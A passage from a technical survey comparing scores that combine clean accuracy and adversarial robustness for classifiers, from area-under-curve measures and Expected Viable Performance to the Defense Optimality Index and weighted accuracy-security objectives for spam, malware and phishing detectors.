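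The attacks were weak, though. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.1, about three times the usual one, but PGD took ten steps of 0.0025, so it could move a pixel by only a quarter of the budget from its starting point. The networks had no defence, yet they kept 9% to 25% accuracy on average, when a proper attack would probably leave almost none. Square Attack also beat PGD on all six CIFAR-10 networks, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. The perfect ranking may therefore describe how networks with almost no robustness perform against a weak attack.

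A better test is Talluri's comparison of the index with full AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, where one version of the index had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of at least 0.81. With no ties, the two methods would order at least nine pairs of networks in ten the same way. Song and colleagues validated the index on convolutional networks, an older design for images, and on one vision transformer, a newer design, which fitted the pattern. Talluri's complaint that they used only convolutional networks therefore isn't quite right.

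By contrast, the earlier *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models* (2021) reports that distances within and between classes can't be used directly as indicators of robustness. Its own indicator is based on how well a clustering algorithm recovers the classes.

The index is also doubtful in principle, because it measures how far apart the clusters are but not how far a small change to the input moves the features. A network that uses only the sign of the tiny feature in Prach and Lampert's construction would sort every input into one of two perfectly tight clusters and get an index of 1, yet an attacker could fool it on every input.

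Talluri uses the index to screen networks before running compute-heavy attacks, and it suits this use because each score takes four seconds. A developer choosing which of hundreds of candidates to attack first may be able to accept an index that ranks one pair in ten in the wrong order.

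## Can one score cover accuracy and every attack strength?

Most of the robust accuracies in the previous sections were measured at a single perturbation budget, such as 8/255. Testing a classifier at many budgets gives a robustness-perturbation curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget. This curve is the most direct way to show accuracy and robustness together, because it starts at clean accuracy, where the budget is zero and an attacker can't change the input.

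For each test image $x_i$, let $d_i$ be the size of the smallest alteration that makes the classifier mislabel it, with $d_i = 0$ if the classifier already gets the image wrong. The curve is the share of the $n$ test images that need more than the budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[d_i > \varepsilon\big]$$

The curve never rises as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one does. Evaluators use the smallest successful alteration they can find in place of $d_i$, so the measured curve is an upper bound on the true one, as is any robust accuracy measured by attacks.

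Drawing the whole curve takes more computation than testing one point, and many researchers don't do it. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) counted 22 papers on robustness at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one budget, and five covered the range of budgets thoroughly.

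### When curves cross

One attack budget is often not enough to rank classifiers, because their curves of accuracy against budget often cross. Risse and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of four training methods on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ∞ budgets, with the following results.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training on a provable bound on the loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
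| Adversarial training plus a term that widens margins | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Widening margins for several distances at once | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Researchers use all three budgets, so they could rank the same network first or last by choosing among them. The networks were small and had been trained for different budgets, so the rankings are weak evidence of which method is best today.

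Risse and colleagues also proved that two classifiers' robustness curves can cross arbitrarily often. Given any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, they construct a data distribution and two classifiers with perfect clean accuracy, one more robust at every budget on the first list and the other more robust at every budget on the second. Testing at a few more budgets therefore can't rule out a reversal between the tested ones, though real curves are probably much smoother than these.

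A curve can also reveal a classifier that fits its training budget too closely. On MNIST and a clothing-image dataset, two networks trained for a budget of 0.1 had curves that bent at about 0.1. Training can cause this bend by moving the decision boundary just beyond the tested distance.

Rankings of strongly defended networks also change with attack strength. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all ten of their ImageNet defences moved by at least two places. They used 1,000 images per test, which gives a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points. Noise can explain swaps between defences with similar accuracy, but probably not most of the moves of five or more places.

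### The area under the curve

The obvious way to reduce a curve to one number is to average its height over a range of budgets from 0 to $M$:

$$A(M) = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

Evaluators measure accuracy at a few attack budgets, join the points with straight lines and compute the area underneath. Dividing that area by the width of the budget range gives the average accuracy. Suppose model A has 95% accuracy at budget 0, 60% at budget 4 and 30% at budget 8 (in steps of 1/255), while model B has 80%, 62% and 45%. From 0 to 4, A averages (95 + 60)/2 = 77.5% and B averages 71%. From 4 to 8, A averages 45% and B averages 53.5%. Over the whole range, A averages 61.3% and B averages 62.3%.

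| Measure | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% | A |
| Robust accuracy at 4 | 60% | 62% | B |
| Average area, 0 to 4 | 77.5% | 71% | A |
| Average area, 0 to 8 | 61.3% | 62.3% | B |

A different classifier leads once the upper limit of the budget range passes about 7.4. When averaging over budgets, the evaluator therefore still has to choose a range, instead of a single budget.

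The distance between classes in a dataset can help decide where the range should stop. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures from different classes in samples of 10,000 pictures. It was 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a collection of German traffic signs. As with the stripes, an attacker can move two inputs to the midpoint between them, so every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness beyond half this distance, not only beyond the full distance, as they conclude. Half the distance is about 34/255 for CIFAR-10 but only 9/255 for the traffic signs. A range that is sensible for one dataset can therefore be too wide for another, although only the closest pairs are affected at first.

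The area equals the average of the distances $d_i$, each capped at $M$, divided by $M$. An image that the classifier mislabels without an attack contributes zero, and one that an attacker can flip with a tiny alteration contributes almost zero. Clean accuracy therefore matters only because an image must be classified correctly without an attack to contribute anything.

The number of budgets tested can hide this. For example, an undefended network might have 95% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy at every budget of 1/255 or more. Its average area under the straight lines is 23.8% if it is measured at 0, 4/255 and 8/255, but 5.9% if it is measured at every step of 1/255 from 0 to 8/255. The coarser grid gives a score four times as high because clean accuracy gets a quarter of the weight instead of a sixteenth.

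Some evaluators leave out an attack budget of zero. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) measures the area under the robust accuracy curve on a grid of budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 and reports clean accuracy separately. This is a reasonable way to summarise robustness, but the area is then not a joint measure of robustness and clean accuracy.

The average area is also the accuracy a user should expect if the attacker's budget is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $M$. That assumption is unrealistic for most uses, since a photo service or a spam filter receives many unaltered inputs. A better average would give budget zero a substantial probability of its own, and A's 15-point lead in clean accuracy would then count for much more.

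### Dividing by clean accuracy

Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide the average area by the accuracy at the start of the range:

$$R = \frac{1}{\rho(\varepsilon_0)\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\int_{\varepsilon_0}^{\varepsilon_1}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon_0 = 0$, the divisor is clean accuracy. They wanted to know whether some kinds of data make classifiers easier to fool. Their networks reached about 99% clean accuracy on MNIST but only about 80% on CIFAR-10, so comparing raw areas would have favoured MNIST from the start.

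The division makes sense for this purpose. The researchers trained 20 networks of each of three designs on each image collection and attacked them at nine strengths from 0 to 0.3. The MNIST networks scored higher at every stage of training examined, except for one design after its first pass through the data. They then blended digits and objects into the same pictures and trained networks to recognise one or the other. Networks trained to recognise the digits mostly scored higher, so the task affects robustness even when the pictures are of the same kind.

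Kunhardt and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which they acknowledge is a weak attack. Some of their CIFAR-10 curves rise again at large budgets. A true robustness-perturbation curve can't rise, so the attack must have missed alterations that fool the classifier. The upper limit of 0.3 also exceeds 0.27, the distance between the closest CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes.

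When used to choose a classifier, the normalised area leaves out most of what a joint score should include. With $\varepsilon_0 = 0$, $R$ is one minus the average attack success rate. The division changes the result for models A and B over the shorter range.

| Range | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4, divided by clean accuracy | 81.6% | 88.8% | B |
| 0 to 8, divided by clean accuracy | 64.5% | 77.8% | B |

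B now leads over both ranges, and its lower clean accuracy helps raise its score. For example, a classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" has 10% accuracy at every budget, so its $R$ is a perfect 1.

Kunhardt and colleagues warn that $R$ misleads when guessing succeeds more often on one task than on another, as with two classes against ten. It can also mislead on a single task, as with the constant classifier. Researchers still use scores of this kind. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for systems that control simulated bodies using a learned model of their surroundings, reports a clean-normalised area but also reports clean performance separately, which avoids most of the problem.

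### Expected Viable Performance

A classifier that is right 30% of the time may be no more useful than one that is right 20% of the time, because nobody would deploy either. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, therefore count only the part of the curve above a threshold τ, the lowest accuracy at which the classifier is still worth using:

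$$\mathrm{EVP}(\tau) = \int_0^{D_\tau} \rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

$D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy first drops below τ. The paper's example is a machine that reads addresses on mail. If an error rate above 5% would cost more than the machine saves, τ is 95%.

Joining the measured points of models A and B with straight lines gives the following scores, in percentage points multiplied by budget steps.

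| Threshold τ | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 103 | 0 | A |
| 70% | 236 | 167 | A |
| 50% | 383 | 442 | B |

B scores zero at a threshold of 85% because its clean accuracy is only 80%. A model therefore scores above zero only if its clean accuracy exceeds the threshold, a condition that neither the plain nor the normalised area imposes. The ranking of the two models reverses at a threshold just above 60%.

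McCoppin and colleagues found the same dependence in real networks. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with three that were adversarially trained at different ℓ2 budgets. The ordinary network ranked first when τ was above about 95%, and the one trained at a budget of 0.25 ranked first between 85% and 95%. As they lowered τ further, networks trained at progressively larger budgets ranked first.

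The threshold takes over the job of the upper limit. A user can often justify a minimum accuracy from the costs of errors, whereas few could say why a range should end at 8/255 and not 12/255. For users who have no such figure, McCoppin and colleagues suggest a default:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{C} + d\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\Big(1-\frac{1}{C}\Big)}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $d$ is a chosen effect size, set to 0.5. This gives 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The last two are far too low to describe a useful classifier. They also make the range longer, since both A and B are still above 25% at budget 8 and the evaluator would have to continue testing until they fell below it.

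McCoppin and colleagues compare their score with two older ones. The accuracy-robustness area, which Woods, Chen and Teuscher proposed in 2019, measures the area between the curve and the accuracy of random guessing. It is zero for the constant classifier, but it counts accuracy slightly above chance at budgets where nobody would use the classifier. ROBY, a software tool, reports the share of a fixed range over which accuracy stays above a threshold. It doesn't measure how far above the threshold the curve is, and the user has to choose the range.

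A classifier's Expected Viable Performance doesn't depend on other classifiers, so it doesn't change when a new defence appears. Its weak point is the sharp cut-off at τ. If the accuracy curve is nearly flat around τ, a small error in measured accuracy changes $D_\tau$ a lot. A weak attack also inflates both the height of the curve and the length of the range. The threshold should be reported with the score, and a user who is unsure of the threshold should check whether changing it by a few points changes the ranking.

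### Adversarial hypervolume

The area under the curve treats a barely correct answer like a confident one. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, replace accuracy with the classifier's margin, the probability it gives the correct label minus the highest probability it gives any other. A negative margin counts as zero. Let $F(z)$ be the lowest margin an attacker can achieve on an image with a budget of $z$. The adversarial hypervolume is approximately the average of $F$ over $N$ evenly spaced budgets:

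$$\mathrm{AH} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F\Big(\frac{i\,\varepsilon}{N}\Big)$$

The name "hypervolume" comes from the study of problems with several competing aims. An attacker wants both a small alteration and a low margin, and the hypervolume is the area under the best combinations of the two. Guo and colleagues run a 20-step gradient attack at each of ten budgets and average the result over the test images. The sum over budgets starts at the first non-zero one, so it leaves out the unaltered image.

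The three CIFAR-10 networks below come from their tests with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, trained without generated images | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 |
| Same design, trained with generated images | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| Larger network from RobustBench | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |

The hypervolume ranks them in the opposite order to both accuracies. Guo and colleagues noticed the rise when they removed the generated images. They attribute it to overconfidence and conclude that evaluators need both measures. They write that the two agree in most of their other comparisons.

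A margin can't exceed 1, so the hypervolume is roughly the area under the accuracy curve multiplied by the average margin on the images that are still classified correctly. If accuracy falls in a straight line between budgets of zero and 8/255, these margins average about 0.88 for the network without generated images, 0.64 for the one with them, and 0.52 for the larger network. Multiplying a network's scores by a large constant, the trick that made PGD fail, would push the margins towards 1 and raise the hypervolume without changing any predicted label.

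A user who relies on a classifier's probabilities may care about its confidence, but high confidence is useful only when it matches how often the classifier is right, and the hypervolume doesn't measure that match. The hypervolume is the least trustworthy of these scores as a joint measure of accuracy and robustness.

Its results also depend on the strength of the attack. An undefended ImageNet network kept 26.98% accuracy at 4/255 in Guo and colleagues' test, although the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept none at 8/255. The ImageNet attack was probably too weak.

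### Areas without an upper limit

Extending the range of attack strengths until every classifier fails would remove the need to choose an upper limit. The area under the curve would then be the average distance $d_i$ over the test images. Researchers who certify classifiers by randomised smoothing have used such a score, the average certified radius, for years. It is the mean of the proven radii, with zero for a wrong answer, and it equals the whole area under the certified accuracy curve.

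Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a classifier that always gives the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius if the evaluator samples enough noisy copies of each input. They illustrate this with two classifiers on a task with two equally common labels and noise of standard deviation 1. One always gives the same label and is right on half the inputs. The other gives the right label for 90% of the noisy copies of every input, so its majority vote is always correct.

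| Noisy copies per input | Same label always | Right on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of copies grows, and the constant classifier stays ahead above 200 copies. The radius grows steeply as the share of correct copies approaches 100%. Raising that share from 99% to 99.9% on one input adds as much radius as raising it from zero to 76% on another, so developers gain the most radius by improving inputs that are already easy.

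Sun and colleagues found ten conference papers that tuned their own base classifiers and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those claims relied on the average radius alone. On hard CIFAR-10 inputs, the leading training methods did worse than plain training with noise. To demonstrate the problem, Sun and colleagues discarded hard inputs during training and gave easy ones extra weight, and their networks reached the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10. They recommend abandoning the average radius and instead reporting how the share of correct noisy copies varies across inputs.

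### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues also use the whole curve, but they measure it with attacks and compare each defence with the best results from a group. Their method begins with minimum-norm attacks. AutoAttack asks whether an alteration within a fixed budget can fool the classifier, while a minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest alteration that can:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is a valid image and the classifier mislabels it}$$

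A typical attack of this kind searches within a radius around the image. When it finds an alteration that fools the classifier, it records the distance and shrinks the radius. Otherwise, it expands the radius. One run gives a distance for every image and therefore the whole curve, whereas an attack with a fixed budget must run again for each point on the curve.

Different attacks do better on different images. *AttackBench* (2024) compared 102 attack implementations and found that none matched the best results of the whole pool. The attack frontier is the curve made by keeping the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. It is the tightest upper bound the pool can provide on the true curve.

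Running every attack in full would take too much computation, so Scionis and colleagues select a combination that comes close to the frontier within a limit of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes through the network per image. They chose the combinations using 17 defences and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 passes, the robust accuracies at the usual ℓ2 budgets were on average 1.5 points lower than AutoAttack's, and so better estimates. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack's were 0.2 points lower.

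The defence frontier takes the opposite choice across classifiers. For each image, it keeps the largest of the distances that the different defences achieve. The Defense Optimality Index divides a classifier's area by the area under this frontier:

$$\mathrm{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}}\rho^{*}_{\mathrm{def}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

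where $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{def}}$ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Suppose there are two images. The smallest successful alterations are 6 and 2 for classifier P, and 3 and 4 for classifier Q. The frontier has 6 and 4, an average of 5. P averages 4 and scores 80%, and Q averages 3.5 and scores 70%.

As this example suggests, the index is the average distance divided by the frontier's average distance. No classifier's distances exceed the frontier's, so the upper limit has no effect. Scionis and colleagues describe the index as relative to the pool of models, which is true of its value. But every model has the same divisor, so adding a stronger defence lowers all the scores by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The order depends on the attacks, the test images and the choice of distance.

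The index can rank networks very differently than accuracy at a single attack budget does. One CIFAR-10 network was adversarially trained only against ℓ1 alterations, whose size is the sum of all the changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is 62.2%, which ranks 14th of 20, but its ℓ2 index of 73.9% ranks third because its accuracy falls slowly at larger budgets. Under ℓ∞, the network with the highest index, 87.7%, ranks third in accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

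Counting those larger budgets is questionable. Suppose one classifier labels every image correctly and withstands alterations just over 8, while another mislabels half the images without an attack but withstands alterations of up to 20 on the rest. Their average distances are about 8 and 10, so the second scores higher despite its 50% clean accuracy. For a classifier that always answers "cat", the average distance is infinite unless the evaluator imposes a limit, because no alteration makes it mislabel a cat. Computing the index only up to a stated budget would avoid the worst of these problems, but the evaluator would again have to choose the range.

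Scionis and colleagues point out that an area doesn't show where along the curve a classifier is strong, and advise practitioners to consider which budgets matter for their use. Developers can also use the curves to compare defences quickly. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes is already below the established defence's curve after 12,000, a developer can stop there, because further attacks can only lower the new defence's curve. However, the established defence's curve is also an upper bound on its robustness, and a better attack could lower it.

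All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so the index would overstate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. Scionis and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest adding black-box attacks. Until someone does, the index is safest to use on ordinary adversarially trained networks.

### Ratios at each strength

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, divide by the best available result separately for each attack, before averaging. Their competitiveness ratio is

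$$\mathrm{CR} = 100 \times \text{average over attacks } P \text{ of } \frac{\mathrm{acc}(f,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the best accuracy any classifier could reach under attack $P$. They estimate it by adversarial training. A second version takes the lowest ratio instead of the average.

If the better of models A and B is the reference at each of the three budgets, A scores 100, 96.8 and 66.7, averaging 87.8, and B scores 84.2, 100 and 100, averaging 94.7. B's accuracy is 15 points lower than A's at budget 0 and 15 points higher at budget 8, but the difference at budget 8 affects the scores much more because the best accuracy there is lower. The ratio therefore gives most weight to the strongest attacks, where every classifier does badly. A better reference classifier at one budget reduces the weight of that budget alone, so it can change the order of the other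 classifiers, unlike with the Defense Optimality Index.

Dai and colleagues pair the ratio with a stability constant, which measures the steepest change in accuracy between an attack used in training and a slightly different one. The constant reveals sudden drops in accuracy just beyond the training budget, which an average can hide.

### One distance and one test set

An area score covers every attack strength, but only for one way of measuring strength, such as ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance. The network with ℓ1 training has the highest ℓ1 index of the 20 defences but ranks 16th under ℓ∞, and the network that leads under ℓ∞ ranks 16th under ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues sensibly publish a separate ranking for each distance and don't combine them, because the right combination depends on what attackers are likely to do.

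Averaging over different attacks can be misleading, because adding a weak attack to the test raises the average without making the classifier any safer. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) introduces AURORA, a score from 0 to 100 for classifiers that work on rows of a table, such as loan applications. One version averages over all the attack methods. The other uses the most effective method for each of the attacker's aims, and this worst-case version is the better guide to security. AURORA also assigns labels to score ranges, such as "Robust" for 61 to 80, but a label means little unless the reader knows which attacks were used.

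All these scores are averages over a fixed set of test inputs. They estimate performance on new inputs from the same source, with the usual sampling error, but give no information about shifted data. McCoppin and colleagues note that Expected Viable Performance can use the severity of fog or camera noise in place of the attacker's budget. This gives a second curve with the same starting point, and the user must again decide how much weight to give each curve.

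## Can accuracy and security be combined in one weighted objective?

In an area score, the weight of clean accuracy depends on which budgets the evaluator tests. A developer can instead measure accuracy and resistance to attack separately, then add them with resistance multiplied by a weight λ. Computer security researchers proposed this for spam filters and malware detectors, where the attacker wants the classifier to label malicious items as legitimate.

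### Security evaluation at design time

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, listed the evaluation of a classifier's security during design as one of the main open issues in their field. A test on held-out data predicts future performance only if later data come from the same source, and an attacker deliberately makes them different. Developers often react only afterwards, by retraining the classifier on each new kind of attack. Biggio and colleagues want them to simulate likely attacks before deployment, in four steps:

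1. Describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and ability to change data, and work out the attacker's best strategy.
2. Describe how that strategy would change the data.
3. Build training and test sets with those changes.
4. Measure performance on these sets in the usual way, and repeat for stronger attacks.

Step 2 treats each class as a mixture. If the attacker alters a share $q$ of the malicious items, the malicious class becomes

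$$p(x \mid \text{malicious}) = q\,p_{\text{altered}}(x) + (1-q)\,p_{\text{unaltered}}(x)$$

The evaluator therefore has to state how common attacks are, which robust accuracy leaves out.

Biggio and colleagues tried the procedure on eight spam filters, built with two learning methods that each used 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 or 20,000 words as features. Both methods learn a weight for every word and add up the weights of the words in an email. The researchers trained the filters on 10,000 emails from TREC 2007, a public collection of about 75,000, and tested them on the next 10,000. The simulated spammer knows all the weights and changes the most influential words, either misspelling words typical of spam or adding words typical of legitimate email.

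Without an attack, all eight filters performed about equally well. One of the filters with 20,000 words was clearly the best at every attack strength, although every filter missed all the spam once the spammer could change 30 to 50 words. Choosing the most secure filter was easy because it did not require giving up accuracy.

In another example, improving security did reduce accuracy. A network intrusion detector has a setting γ that controls how closely its model of normal traffic follows individual training examples. With no attack, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. When the attacker could insert samples into the training data, γ = 0.5 became the worse setting at about 1% inserted samples, while performance with γ = 0.01 barely changed until the share passed 30%. Judging by the curves, Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01, which gives up a little accuracy for much more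 security. They also ask for feature selection methods that consider how easily an attacker can manipulate features as well as how well the features separate the classes.

### Adding security to accuracy

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2016) combines accuracy and security in one weighted objective for choosing a classifier's features. Using only some of the available features makes a classifier faster and can improve its accuracy on new data, but it can also make the classifier easier to evade. Suppose every spam email contains the same ten words and no legitimate email contains any of them. A filter that checks for one of the words labels every email correctly, and so does a filter that flags any email with at least five of the ten. But a spammer can evade the first filter by misspelling one word, and has to misspell six to evade the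 second.

To choose $m$ features out of $d$, the method looks for the selection θ that solves

$$\max_{\theta}\; G(\theta) + \lambda S(\theta) \quad \text{such that } \sum_{k=1}^{d}\theta_k = m$$

Each $\theta_k$ is 1 if the method keeps feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. $G$ is the estimated generalisation, which in the experiments is clean accuracy. $S$ is the hardness of evasion, the average number of changes an attacker needs to make to a malicious item before the classifier accepts it as legitimate:

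$$S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \text{malicious})}\big[c(x^*_\theta, x_\theta)\big]$$

Here $x^*$ is the closest altered version of $x$ that evades detection, and $c$ counts the changes. In the example, $G$ is 1 for both filters, while $S$ is 1 for the one-word filter and 6 for the other.

$S$ is the average distance from the previous section, computed over malicious items only, and it has the same weaknesses. For example, it has no finite value for a filter that marks every email as spam.

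### How the selection works

The method adapts two standard procedures. Forward selection builds up the set of features one at a time:

1. Start with no features.
2. Add each unused feature in turn to the current set, train a classifier on each resulting set, and estimate its $G$ and $S$ on data held out from that training.
3. Divide λ by the largest $S$ among these candidates.
4. Keep the feature whose candidate has the highest $G + \lambda S$, using the rescaled λ.
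5. Repeat from step 2 until the set has $m$ features.

Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at a time by the same rule.

Every estimate of $S$ requires a simulated attack on a newly trained classifier. The attack follows the gradient to make a malicious item look more legitimate until the classifier accepts it, then moves it back towards the original while the classifier still accepts it. It runs once from the original item and once from the nearest legitimate one, and keeps the result closer to the original. Words are either present or absent, so for emails the attack uses the gradient to pick the most promising words and tries adding or removing them one at a time. As with other simulated attacks, the measured $S$ is an upper bound.

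Building sets of every size from 1 to 499 out of 500 features takes a lot of computation, because it means training and attacking classifiers on about 125,000 candidate sets. To reduce this computation, Zhang, Chan and colleagues considered weight evenness, a measure of how equally a filter spreads its weights over its features. Earlier researchers had reasoned that an attacker must change more words when no single word matters much. But across 200 trained filters, weight evenness had almost no correlation with $S$, possibly because it ignores which words the emails contain.

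### Results on spam and PDF malware

For the spam experiment, Zhang, Chan and colleagues again used TREC 2007, reduced to the 500 most informative words. They tried λ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and chose the highest value that lowered the detection rate without an attack by no more than one percentage point when the filter wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate emails. This gave λ = 0.5. They then repeated the experiment five times, each time with 2,500 emails for training and 2,500 for testing.

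Without an attack, ordinary feature selection sometimes detected slightly more spam, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the spammer could change up to 20 words, the new method detected significantly more, whether the spammer knew the filter exactly or had to train a substitute on 500 emails. A small loss of accuracy could easily go undetected in five repeats, so the evidence that the method helps under attack is stronger than the evidence that it doesn't reduce accuracy without one. Even with the new method, changing 20 words was enough to evade the filter almost every time, including when the spammer relied on the substitute.

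The second experiment used PDF files, about half of which carried malware. The features were counts of 114 keywords that describe a file's structure. Removing a keyword can break a file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. Zhang, Chan and colleagues used backward elimination, set λ to 0.9, and ran ten repeats with 500 files for training and 500 for testing.

The new method was better on average, but the results varied much more between repeats. Only a few of the differences were significant against an attacker with full knowledge. Against an attacker with a substitute classifier, the gains were significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than three keywords. The method mostly kept keywords that are more common in malicious files, which makes sense because an attacker who can't remove keywords can't hide them.

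Later work has built on the criterion. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, a 2026 paper on combining several classifiers, describes the method as giving up some ordinary accuracy to gain resistance to evasion.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, studied ordinary feature reduction, which includes no term for security. They applied four reduction methods to five kinds of classifier on a data set with 16 classes, and the effects varied with the classifier and the attack. For example, one method made a decision tree more vulnerable to altered inputs, while the other three made it less vulnerable. The attack on test inputs was weak because it added the same number to every feature.

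Meymani and Razavi-Far compared methods by a mitigation score, the drop in accuracy under attack before feature reduction minus the drop afterwards. Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 60% before feature reduction and from 70% to 50% afterwards. The drop shrinks from 35 points to 20, so the score is +15, although the new classifier is worse both with and without an attack. They acknowledge that the score measures relative improvement, not absolute performance. A weighted objective avoids this problem because a classifier that is worse on both $G$ and $S$ always gets a lower total.

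### The value of one word

$G$ is a fraction and $S$ is a number of words, so λ has to convert one into the other. Suppose filter A has $G = 0.98$ and $S = 4$, and filter B has $G = 0.95$ and $S = 10$. Dividing $S$ by its maximum of 10, as the algorithm does, gives 0.4 for A and 1 for B. The totals are then $0.98 + 0.4\lambda$ for A and $0.95 + \lambda$ for B. They are equal at λ = 0.05, and B's is higher at λ = 0.1.

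Now add filter C, which is very hard to evade but inaccurate, and keep λ at 0.1.

| Filter | $G$ | $S$ | Total with A and B only | Total with C included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 4 | 1.020 | 0.990 |
| B | 0.95 | 10 | 1.050 | 0.975 |
| C | 0.70 | 40 | – | 0.800 |

Adding C to the comparison puts A ahead of B, even though C itself ranks last. B is three points less accurate than A but makes the spammer change six more words, so B is the better choice for anyone who values a word at more than half a point. With only A and B, λ = 0.1 makes a word worth one point. Adding C raises the maximum $S$ to 40, so the same λ makes a word worth only a quarter of a point.

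The Defense Optimality Index also divides by a figure that depends on the pool of models, but it divides the whole score, so the models stay in the same order. Here the division affects only one of the two terms, so the value of a word can change at every step of the selection algorithm. Zhang, Chan and colleagues rescaled because $S$ tends to grow with the number of features, but a developer comparing finished classifiers should fix the value of a word in advance.

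Real leaderboards have the same problem. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on a knowledge test by averaging their ranks on accuracy, speed and length of answer. In one subject, adding Llama 2 to a list of 15 models reversed the order of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

Economists call the missing property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule with this property can merge every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking while respecting unanimous preferences and not simply copying one of the rankings. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority voting between measures can still work when the rankings follow certain patterns. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings, which discard the size of each difference. A sum of $G$ and $S$ with fixed weights keeps the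 sizes and compares A with B the same way whether or not C exists.

Counting words also treats all changes as equally difficult. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each change by the effort it takes the attacker. A change that takes up to a day scores about 1, and a change that takes several weeks, such as building up a site's traffic, scores about 4. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest total score of any set of changes that makes a phishing site pass as legitimate.

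Allagan and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on a public set of 11,055 websites. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 96.5%, but the median evasion cost was 2 for all four. Three features accounted for 82% to 96% of the edits in the lowest-cost evasions, depending on the classifier. They point out that if at least half of the detected sites can evade detection with a single edit of the lowest possible cost, the median can't exceed that cost for any classifier.

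With the median cost as $S$, the four classifiers would tie on security, so the objective would rank them by accuracy whatever the value of λ. Developers would have to change the features to improve security, which supports building the security term into feature selection. Removing only some of the features that are easy to change may not be enough. A set of eight features that were mostly hard to fake still had a median cost of 2, because it included one that attackers can change easily.

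When the attacker has little time, some sites can't evade detection at any price, which would make the average cost of evasion infinite. Allagan and colleagues therefore report the median cost among sites that can evade detection, and the share of sites that can't evade it on a given budget.

### Who sets the weight

The mixture of altered and unaltered items suggests a natural weight. If an attacker alters a share $p$ of all inputs, the expected accuracy is

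$$(1-p) \times \text{clean accuracy} + p \times \text{robust accuracy}$$

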